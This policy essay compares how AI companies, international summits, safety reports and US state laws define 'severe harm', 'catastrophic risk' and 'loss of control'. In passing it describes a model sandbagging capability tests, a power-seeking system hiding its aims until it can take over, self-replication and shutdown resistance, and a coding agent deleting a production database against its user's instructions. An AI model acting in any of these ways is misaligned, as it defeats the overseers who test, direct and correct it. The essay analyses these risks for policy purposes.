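Google DeepMind has used the term "severe harm" throughout. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) introduced its framework in May 2024 as a way to identify capabilities that could cause such harm, and the term still appears in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published that April. The 2026 version adds a lower tier for "significant but not severe" harm. Its glossary uses "severe" and "significant" to define the tiers but doesn't define either word, and it gives no figures for deaths or damage.

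This makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether Google DeepMind has put a danger in the right tier. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, welcomed the new tier but noted that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

Google DeepMind's lower tier includes the point at which it can no longer rule out a model "significantly undermining human control". The company treats this as the level where such risks begin, and reserves the upper tier for models that greatly speed up or fully automate AI research.

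### One attack, six definitions

Suppose criminals use an AI model to shut down hospitals and power stations in several cities, which they could not have done without the model. The attack kills 400 people, gravely injures 300 more and causes $6 billion in losses. The table compares these figures with the definitions.

| Policy | Term | Figures | Does the attack qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Catastrophic risk | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, as examples | Probably not |
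| OpenAI, 2023 | Catastrophic risk | "Many" people killed or severely harmed, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Probably |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Severe harm | None | Unclear |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Catastrophic risk | None in the definition | Probably not |
| OpenAI's legal framework, May 2026 | Systemic risk | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from one incident | Yes |

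The last row comes from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law. OpenAI therefore has two policies in force that classify the same attack differently. It acknowledges in the newer policy that the other, its Preparedness Framework, may define catastrophic risk differently.

If the attack killed 4,000 people instead of 400, it would meet every definition in the table that contains a number. It might still not meet Anthropic's current definition, because an attack can kill 4,000 people without fundamentally destabilizing global systems.

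OpenAI and Anthropic still could not ignore a model that made the smaller attack possible. Their frameworks cover the harm a model *could* cause, and a model that can shut down several cities' hospitals could probably do much worse if someone else used it.

### What OpenAI's change altered

OpenAI did not explain why it replaced "catastrophic risk" with "severe harm". The 2025 framework's change log has 12 entries, and none covers the replacement. In an appendix, OpenAI still describes its safety advisers as judging evidence about "catastrophic risk", which suggests that the editors overlooked it. OpenAI comes closest to giving a reason in a footnote, where it says that it chose "a high bar" so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

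The clearest practical effect was on persuasion, which OpenAI had tracked in 2023 alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. The 2025 framework tracks a capability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and if the harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not qualify and left it to usage rules and monitoring.

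The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's case for dropping persuasion unconvincing. He pointed to OpenAI's own earlier description of the worst case, a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Such a model would very likely be capable of severe harm. Google DeepMind tracks harmful manipulation under the same term, although it calls that part of its framework exploratory. So the term "severe harm" didn't require OpenAI to drop persuasion, and the tests for measurability and immediacy probably mattered more.

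OpenAI's rules for releasing models also changed, but by less than Fortune (2025) suggested. Fortune reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable precautions, having previously ruled out anything above "medium". But the 2023 levels measured the risk that remained after safeguards, whereas the 2025 levels describe what a model can do before them, so a dangerous model with very good safeguards might have passed under either version.

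OpenAI did loosen its rules in another way. It may now relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that it publicly acknowledges doing so, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. But Anthropic's 2025 policy contained a similar exception even though Anthropic had kept the word "catastrophic", so OpenAI's change of vocabulary is a poor explanation for the looser rule.

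OpenAI also continued to plan for AI that escapes human control. The critical assessment *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* rates the new version much better than the old one on misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend), but describes the safeguards as too vague to be much of a commitment. Extinction still falls under OpenAI's definition of severe harm, since it would kill far more than thousands of people. The main outcome the definition no longer covers is an AI takeover that kills nobody and does little economic damage, which the 2023 wording included as an existential risk.

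#### Astra and the promised rewrite

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached "Critical", the highest level in its framework. The framework's 2025 text calls for a halt to further development at that level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls and put the model's agents under constant monitoring.

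Later that month, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI would revise its rules after a security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, was still on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on September 1. Two days later the company released the model with stronger protections, described in its *Safety overview* (2026). The April 2025 framework appears to be the latest published version, so "severe harm" is still OpenAI's term.

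Astra got its rating because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI could decide this without estimating how many people might die, and the rating would presumably have been the same if the framework had still used the word "catastrophic".

### Why companies might prefer these words

Companies can test for "severe harm" more easily than for extinction. Engineers can check whether a model helps a novice through the steps of making a known pathogen, but they have no comparable test for whether it will end humanity. When OpenAI published its first framework, its head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, said "We really need to have science", according to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023).

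Lawyers can also work with a figure such as 50 deaths, and OpenAI's legal framework takes its figures from California's law. But a company's lawyers may sometimes prefer a vague term. Anthropic relies on "plain meaning", so it isn't committed to a number. It also handles legal definitions elsewhere, so it can revise its voluntary policy without changing its compliance documents.

A third possible motive is that milder words alarm customers and regulators less. This is a reasonable guess, but none of the three companies gives it as a reason. A hospital considering buying an AI system would presumably rather read about severe harm than about human extinction.

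### Does "catastrophic" hide the real fear?

Some people who work on AI safety think companies use "catastrophic" to obscure what their own staff fear. The word can also describe a bank losing $500 million, so readers may not realize that anyone means extinction. Critics have made this charge against Anthropic in particular, complaining that its website and papers mentioned only catastrophe, never extinction or disempowerment. Anthropic's chief executive signed the extinction statement, and one of its researchers publicly warned of human extinction in 2026.

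This charge was always a little too strong as a description of Anthropic's policy. Even the 2023 version required the company to forbid uses that could threaten "the continued existence of humankind". Since February 2026, the definition itself has named existential threats, though only in a footnote. The charge now fits OpenAI better, because the company removed existential risk from its definition without listing the change.

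Defenders of the milder terms reply that a policy must name things people can measure. They add that an AI system too weak to kill thousands of people is also too weak to kill everyone, so a company that guards against the smaller disaster also guards against the larger one, without first having to win an argument about extinction.

The second point may not hold for a power-seeking system, which might behave well until it was strong enough to take over. In that case, no smaller disaster would come first as a warning. Capability tests partly address this problem because they can reveal what a model could do even if it has never done it, but they work less well if the model deliberately underperforms. OpenAI lists this possibility, known as sandbagging, as a research topic, and its fallback is to assume that the model is as capable as a cautious estimate allows.

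Measurability is a good reason to base safeguards on capabilities, but a weak reason to avoid the word "extinction". Nobody can measure "thousands of deaths" in advance either. For either outcome, a company tests for a capability and then reasons about what might follow from it. A company can also name existential threats and still test its models, as Anthropic now does.

The demand for measurability had a more serious effect on which capabilities OpenAI tracks. In 2025 it moved two from its tracked categories to a list for further research: a model's ability to act for long periods without human direction, and its ability to survive and copy itself while resisting shutdown. OpenAI said its account of how these capabilities would cause harm was not yet mature enough for the closer scrutiny that tracked categories receive. They are among the capabilities most relevant to a loss of control,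 so critics have better grounds to object to this decision than to the word "severe".

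## Loss of control in government and scientific documents, 2023–2026

In 2025, OpenAI moved the abilities most relevant to loss of control onto a research list, while officials and legislators were writing the term into a European code of practice and an American bill. Scientists advising governments had already defined it. At AI summits, however, ministers and national leaders moved away from such language. They jointly warned of "issues of control" in 2023, but their 2026 joint text did not contain that phrase or the words "risk" or "safety".

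### Four summits

Rishi Sunak made his case for the Bletchley summit at the Royal Society on October 26, 2023, six days before the summit opened. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) spoke of chemical weapons, terrorism and fraud, then of "the most unlikely but extreme cases", in which humanity could "lose control of AI completely" through superintelligence. He then immediately quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction, as if loss of control and extinction were the same danger. He also promised to push hard for the first international statement on the nature of these risks.

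In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anybody intended it. They said substantial risks could also come from misuse and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". That phrase could cover anything from a chatbot that ignores its instructions to an AI takeover. The declaration doesn't contain the terms "extinction", "existential", "superintelligence" or "loss of control". The signatories were especially concerned about dangers in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

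Six months later, in Seoul, "severe" replaced "catastrophic", but the ministers were more exact about control than their predecessors. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) recognized that severe risks could come from a model's ability or tendency to "evade human oversight". Its examples were getting around safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, and a model copying itself without permission. These are specific enough for an engineer to test, unlike an "issue of control". The ministers also promised to guard against "the full spectrum of AI risks", almost the words Kamala Harris had used in London.

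They planned to work out, before the next summit, the thresholds at which a risk becomes severe. China took part in the discussions but did not sign. The UK government's announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, gave no reason.

France hosted the next summit, in February 2025, and renamed it the AI Action Summit. The final statement (AI Action Summit, 2025) has nothing about thresholds, severe risks or human control. The only specific risks it names are those "to information integrity". *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* (Hersey, 2025) reports that an early draft committed governments to monitor progress on the promises made at Bletchley and Seoul. In the final version, they merely "note" those promises. The final version also dropped a reference to the work of the international network of AI safety institutes. The newsletter Transformer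 published a leaked text before the summit ended and complained, in *Leaked*, that it built on none of the earlier commitments.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who attended the summit, wrote *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* for RUSI, a British defense think tank. He cites a *Times* report that the United States had insisted that the statement not mention existential risk, the environmental effects of AI or the United Nations. The published statement mentions both the environment and the United Nations, so if the report is right, the Americans got their way only on existential risk. That was an easy concession, since neither the Bletchley nor the Seoul text had used the term.

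The French hosts also seem to have needed little persuading. Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls that speakers in the opening address dismissed existential risk as science fiction, and that participants had to present company safety frameworks in hotels around the city. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety.

The United States and Britain refused to sign anyway. British officials said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Twycross (2025), a minister, gave the House of Lords the same reason five months later. But in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, said it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. The objection does fit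 what was missing, though, since Britain had signed two earlier declarations that mentioned both the misuse of AI and human oversight, and this one mentioned neither.

India had signed the declarations at all three earlier summits. At the Paris summit, its prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that some people worry about machines becoming more intelligent than humans, but that only humans hold the key to their own future. He hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and its declaration mentioned danger even less than the Paris text had. Governments at the AI Impact Summit (2026) called for AI that is "secure, trustworthy and robust" and noted the importance of understanding its "potential security aspects".

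Although the declaration came out a day late, its paragraph on security was not a last-minute compromise. The same paragraph was already in a version dated February 10, which officials circulated in Brussels as the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, who complained afterward that people had discussed loss of control and other risks "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever" and that none of it reached the official outcome. The AI companies made two new promises in Delhi, to publish data on how people use their systems and to test them in more languages, but neither concerned control.

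| Summit | Gravest wording | Wording on control | US | China | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "unintended issues of control" | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | "severe risks" | "evade human oversight" | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | "risks of AI to information integrity" | None | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |
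| New Delhi, February 2026 | None | None | Signed | Signed | Signed |

The New Delhi text has by far the most endorsements, 92 on the Indian foreign ministry's list. But rival powers can also agree on a text that mentions danger, since the United States and China both endorsed the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley. By 2025 the American government had changed, and the new one had a different view of what summits were for. In Delhi its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected centralized oversight of AI and invited other countries to build on American technology.

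### Two institutes drop "safety"

Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute's new name on February 14, 2025, three days after the Paris summit. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that it matched what the public expected of such a body. Other parts of his department would deal with bias and discrimination.

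Ministers presented this as a change of label. In the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said "The work of the AI Security Institute won't change", though the release also announced a new team on criminal misuse. In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) described the listed dangers as priorities the staff had "always focussed on". That may be true of their daily work, but when the institute was founded, Sunak promised that it would explore every risk "from social harms like bias and misinformation" up to the most extreme.

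The British change therefore removed the mildest harms but kept the gravest. In both the letter and the statement to Parliament, Kyle cited a scientific warning that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. This warning describes loss of control without using the term. Ó hÉigeartaigh quotes a blunter statement Kyle had made elsewhere, that losing "oversight and control" of advanced AI would be catastrophic and that we must avoid it "at all costs".

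The American change had a different purpose. On June 3, 2025, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The new center would be industry's main contact in the government and help guard American companies against burdensome foreign rules. It would still test models, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

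Testers can already show that a model helps someone attack a network, which makes that risk "demonstrable." Nobody can demonstrate a permanent loss of control before it happens, but testers can demonstrate some of the abilities that would lead to it, such as deceiving an overseer. The center could therefore study loss of control under its new instructions, though Lutnick's list doesn't include that work. The closest item is "covert, malicious behavior" in AI systems made by America's adversaries, which suggests that a foreign government is giving the orders.

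### The Safety Reports

Sunak had also proposed an expert panel on AI, modeled on the one that reviews climate science for governments. It became the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio leads. Diplomats did not negotiate its wording line by line as they do a summit declaration, and loss of control has a section to itself. (Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, told Bengio in Paris that it was "very, very long" and that she had got through the first 100 of 400 pages.)

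The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines loss of control as a hypothetical future situation in which nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems any longer and people have "no clear path to regaining control". The scenarios that experts usually discuss require an AI system to have abilities well beyond those of the systems of the time, which let it undermine human control, and to use them. It might do so because of a technical fault or because somebody built it to. Outcomes vary in severity, and some experts think they could include the marginalization or extinction of humanity. Some experts consider loss of control implausible, some expect it, and others give it a modest chance but think it serious enough to deserve attention.

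The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) changed the second half of the definition. In the version quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), the systems operate outside anyone's control "and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". This includes a case where people could eventually recover control of an AI system, but only by shutting down most of the internet for a month. The older wording left open whether that would be a "clear path".

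*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* supports the new definition on the grounds that it limits the term to scenarios with catastrophic or existential risk, which need a different emergency response from ordinary failures. I doubt that the definition does this on its own, because the cost of fixing a problem is a poor measure of the damage it does in the meantime. A program that copied itself onto millions of computers and then did nothing might be extremely costly to remove, so it would meet the definition, although it might never hurt anyone.

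### Systemic risk and the European Code

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts the gravest risks in a legal category called "systemic risk", a term that bank regulators already used for failures that spread through a whole financial system. Under the Act, a systemic risk comes specifically from the most capable general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the European market, either because the models reach so many people or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths. An explanatory passage repeats the Bletchley phrase about "unintended issues of control" almost word for word, so the vague wording of 2023 remained in European law after the summits had stopped using it.

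A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet the Act's requirements. It names four systemic risks that every covered developer must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code defines loss of control as the danger that people will no longer be able to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the rest of the passage, which lists things that may cause such risks, including deception, self-replication, self-improvement, power-seeking and resistance to having one's goals changed.

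Unlike the Safety Reports, the Code doesn't require the loss of control to last. It also sets the standard at *reliable* direction, and people often can't reliably direct present models. The Code describes the loss in terms of what humans can no longer do, rather than the AI's resulting situation, as the Safety Reports do.

### An American bill and a Chinese framework

In the United States, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely advanced AI systems are to cause several kinds of harm, including loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) quotes the bill's definition of loss of control at length. The study is by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive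 behavior.

The senators defined loss of control by listing seven kinds of conduct joined with "or", so any one is enough. An AI system might act against its instructions, break rules set by its operators, change its own safety constraints, go beyond its intended scope, pursue unintended goals, subvert oversight or shutdown, or behave unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity". On the most natural reading, only the last requires harm. A chatbot that answers in English when told to answer in French would then meet the bill's definition, which the senators can hardly have intended.

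A Chinese national standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. Its list of ethical risks included the possibility that AI might become uncontrollable in the future, with systems that acquire outside resources, replicate themselves, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. A second version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The framework described a contest between AI and humanity much more openly than the European Code did, and it included self-awareness, which isn't in the Code's list. It gave no test for deciding when control has been lost.

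At a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety signed a statement on AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control, posing catastrophic and existential risks". In Singapore, an international group of researchers defined loss of control in nearly the same way as the 2025 Safety Report, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a separate section on assessing the risk.

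### Degrees of losing control

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies to see what scenarios people describe when they write about loss of control. Forty scenarios met at least one of four official or expert definitions, but only 12 of these were concrete enough to estimate what the outcome would cost. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction. The others included engineered pandemics, a large war, and failures of critical infrastructure.

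They then proposed three degrees of loss of control. *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded loss of control* does great damage and is hard, though still possible, to contain. *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

Two measures separate the degrees. Severity means how many people an event affects and how badly, which is close to Bostrom's scope and intensity. Persistence means how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing further harm and to interrupt the harm already under way. Stix and colleagues estimated both in dollars and converted the dollars to a scale with the formula

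score = 100 × log<sub>10</sub>(cost) ÷ log<sub>10</sub>(5.5 × 10<sup>14</sup>)

so that extinction, which they priced at $550 trillion, scores 100. Each tenfold increase in cost adds about seven points. The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is at $1.4 billion, or 62 points. They took it from an American government assessment of 2011, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted it for inflation.

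The scheme gives officials a vocabulary for saying that an incident is real but small. Its data support it less well than the graph suggests. The literature contains so little about persistence that Stix and colleagues used the same dollar figure for both severity and persistence, so the 12 points can't show whether severe events are also persistent. Even the least expensive scenario would cost about $30 billion, so none of the 12 is a deviation, the lowest degree. The sample therefore doesn't connect the observed events that the lowest degree describes with the imagined events that the upper two describe.

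A dollar scale also misses a bloodless takeover that leaves the economy running. Stix and colleagues excluded human disempowerment as too uncertain to estimate. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, instead uses warning levels from 0 to 5, according to *Signals in the Noise* (2026).

### Why officials can use the term

Officials don't explain in these documents why they chose "loss of control", but the term has advantages for them. A minister who warns of extinction will be asked how likely it is, and the surveys of AI researchers showed that there is no good answer. Loss of control can be worth preventing whatever comes after it. The Safety Reports could define it and list the abilities that lead to it while recording that experts disagree about its likelihood and outcome. Kyle could call it catastrophic without having to say how people would die.

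"Loss of control" also sounds like a problem that engineers and security services already deal with. Aviation regulators use the term when an aircraft departs from its intended flight path, and road safety officials use it when a car turns away from the driver's course. In American cybersecurity rules, it can mean that someone has accessed personal data without authorization. Stix and colleagues searched these fields for a definition that would suit AI but found none, because the meaning varies even within a single industry. This variation matters less to a government, which can assign a familiar-sounding problem to an existing department with an existing budget. The phrase also lacks the associations with longtermism and Silicon Valley that "existential risk" had picked up. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarized the 2026 Safety Report for its members and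 listed loss of control among the risks from malfunctions, alongside flawed code and bad medical advice.

Rival states can share the term because they can use it without accusing one another. A warning about AI-made weapons or propaganda raises the question of who would use them, whereas a system outside anyone's control would be as much a problem for the Chinese Communist Party as for the White House. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, at a time when they agreed on little else about AI. It also helps a little that Chinese has one ordinary word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so the distinction that Kyle thought worth a new name is hard to translate.

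The argument is limited because the term did not get into the Paris or New Delhi declarations either. Wording that rivals can share does not help if their leaders would rather discuss investment.

### Whose control, over what, and for how long

"Loss of control" is a convenient term because it is broad, but its breadth also makes it hard to apply. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* called it "poorly defined to date", and the paper points out that a chatbot getting around a guardrail is technically a loss-of-control event. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the more basic criticism that the usual definitions never explain what control is. It also argues that people can lose control without AI gaining any. This would happen if the AI systems balancing a power grid all failed at once and nobody could restart the grid.

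Suppose thieves steal a powerful model and it obeys them perfectly. The developer has lost control of it, but the Safety Reports would class this as misuse because someone still controls the model. The European definition refers to "humans" without specifying which ones. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's definition depends on what the "designers or operators" intended, and the thieves may well count as operators.

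The documents also differ in what people might lose control of. The European Code is about a single model. The signatories of the March 2023 pause letter feared losing control "of our civilization", which could happen even if every individual model still had a working off switch. At Seoul, ministers wrote about *oversight*, which is different from control. A company that never reads its AI agents' logs has no oversight of them, but it can still turn them off.

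Definitions also differ in how capable the AI has to be. Sunak connected loss of control with superintelligence, while Stuart Russell, the textbook author who signed the extinction statement, requires only a "sufficiently capable machine".

The definitions also differ on whether a brief, harmless escape counts as loss of control. Suppose a model copies itself to an outside server, and engineers find and delete the copy the same afternoon. Under the Safety Reports' definition, this is at most a warning, since people had a clear and easy way to regain control. The European definition has no minimum duration, so those few hours could count. The senators' definition would include the escape if the model had broken a single rule. Stix and colleagues would call it a deviation if it caused any inconvenience. They have no obvious place for a harmless self-copying program that nobody can remove, because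 they define their degrees as if severity and persistence rise together.

The definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same incident. In 2025, an AI coding system deleted a company's entire production database, the live data its service depended on, although its user had explicitly told it not to change anything. Stix and colleagues applied the European Code and the 2025 Safety Report to this case. Under the Code's definition it was arguably a loss of control, because the user could not reliably direct the system, but under the Safety Report's it was not, because regaining control was simple. It would not count under the 2026 wording either, since stopping the system was neither impossible nor extremely costly.

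The European "yes" needs a qualification because the Code treats loss of control as a kind of systemic risk, and an incident involving one company's database has no significant impact on the European market. The incident is better described as evidence of the risk than as an instance of it. A developer covered by the Code would still have good reason to study why its model failed to follow an instruction, even if no regulator thought there had been a serious loss of control.

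Stix and colleagues worry that if every disobedient coding tool counts as a loss of control, officials will get so many warnings that they ignore them, but that if only an irreversible escape counts, officials may miss smaller failures that could have warned them. The broad definition seems better for incident-reporting rules, because a deleted database takes little effort to report and several similar reports might reveal a pattern. An emergency plan needs the narrow definition. When the same term covers both, a minister who reads of a "loss of control incident" still has to ask whether it involved data that has since been restored or a system that nobody can turn off.

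## Casualty and damage thresholds in US state laws, 2024–2026

California, New York and Illinois now all define a "catastrophic risk" as one in which an AI model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. None of the three definitions mentions extinction, although it would exceed the casualty threshold. The states arrived at the same numbers after nearly two years and one veto.

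### From "mass casualties" to 50 people

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote California's first attempt, SB 1047, which both houses passed in late August 2024. The gravest outcome in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) was a "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, caused either by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or by an AI model that acted with little supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, only mass casualties counted. The bill did not define "mass casualties" and also covered other grave harms of "comparable severity", so a court would have had to decide how many deaths were enough.

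SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a July 2025 hearing, quotes his reasons. He agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected to a solution not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and what they can do. He then convened a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025.

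That same month New York's legislature passed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (New York State Senate, 2025), or RAISE Act. It kept the term "critical harm" but defined it as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Like SB 1047, it prohibited developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of such harm.

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, replaced the term "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk". The July 2025 draft set the threshold at more than 100 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". By September, the bill had lowered the casualty figure to 50 and dropped "scheme, or course of conduct". Newsom signed it on September 29 and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, described it as a blueprint for other states.

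Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, with agreed amendments that rewrote it on California's model, according to Justine Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). Illinois also used California's casualty threshold of 50 people in SB 315, though an earlier Illinois bill, HB 3506, had set the threshold for a "critical risk" at more than 100. The legislature adopted SB 315 on May 29, 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6.

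| Measure | Term | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | Limited to one incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | Critical harm | "Mass casualties" | $500 million or more | No |
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | Critical harm | 100 or more | $1 billion or more | No |
| SB 53, draft of July 2025 | Catastrophic risk | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | One incident, scheme or course of conduct |
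| SB 53, signed September 2025 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes |
| RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes |
| SB 315, signed July 2026 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes |

The casualty threshold in SB 53 fell from 100 people to 50, an apparent victory for advocates of regulation, while legislators were narrowing the rest of the bill. A second analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) from September, lists more than a dozen ways they had narrowed it to meet opposition. They had dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. The list does not mention the lower casualty threshold.

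The threshold also mattered less than before. Under SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act, it would have helped determine which models a company could release. In SB 53, it mainly determines which dangers a company has to write about. A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, but the law does not forbid any release outright. The lower figure may have survived because companies can more readily accept a low threshold when crossing it creates paperwork instead of a ban, though the committee's analysis doesn't give a reason.

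### What has to be true for a risk to be "catastrophic"

The definition of catastrophic risk in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has several conditions, and a risk must meet all of them. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", though the law gives no probability for either word. The test in SB 1047 was whether a risk was *unreasonable*, which gives a court reason to weigh the danger against the model's benefits. A risk can be foreseeable and material however large those benefits are.

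The risk must come from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, which the law defines as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A model that a company uses only internally can therefore also pose a catastrophic risk under the law.

The developer's activity must "materially contribute" to the harm, but it need not be the only or main cause. New York's first version set a stricter test for cases where another person caused the harm, such as a terrorist using the model. The company's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct had to be a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the harm had to be one that better design or security could have prevented or reduced. The amended act has no such test.

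Deaths and serious injuries count toward the same total. On the natural reading, an attack that kills nobody but seriously injures 51 people meets the threshold, and so does one that kills 20 and seriously injures 31. People often describe the threshold as "50 deaths", which makes it sound higher than it is.

All the harm must arise from "a single incident", a term the law does not define. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things:

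- giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Neither SB 1047 nor the first RAISE Act had listed evading control as a separate kind of harmful conduct, although New York would have required developers to test for it. Under the statute's wording, evading control is now one of the ways in which an incident can cause the harm, but the harm must still exceed 50 people or $1 billion. Some summaries give the impression that evading control is enough by itself. Gluck, for example, comments that both laws set high thresholds and define catastrophic risk "to also include additional model behaviors, such as evading developer control", although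 Gluck's summary of the definition, in the next column, is correct.

Errors in the figures are common too. Gluck gives the casualty threshold as "50+", but exactly 50 people would not be enough. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026), a news report on the Illinois signing, gives the damage threshold as $1 million instead of $1 billion.

#### What the list of conduct leaves out

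The law's conditions on conduct exclude more risks than its casualty and damage thresholds do. The risk of a mass shooting planned with a chatbot's help is not a catastrophic risk under the law, even if the shooter might kill 60 people, because guns are not on the list of weapons and a human, not the model, commits the murders. The law also excludes the risk of a cyberattack that a human hacker directs throughout, even if the model writes all the code. The July draft covered a model's ability to "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack, but the final version requires the model to act without meaningful oversight.

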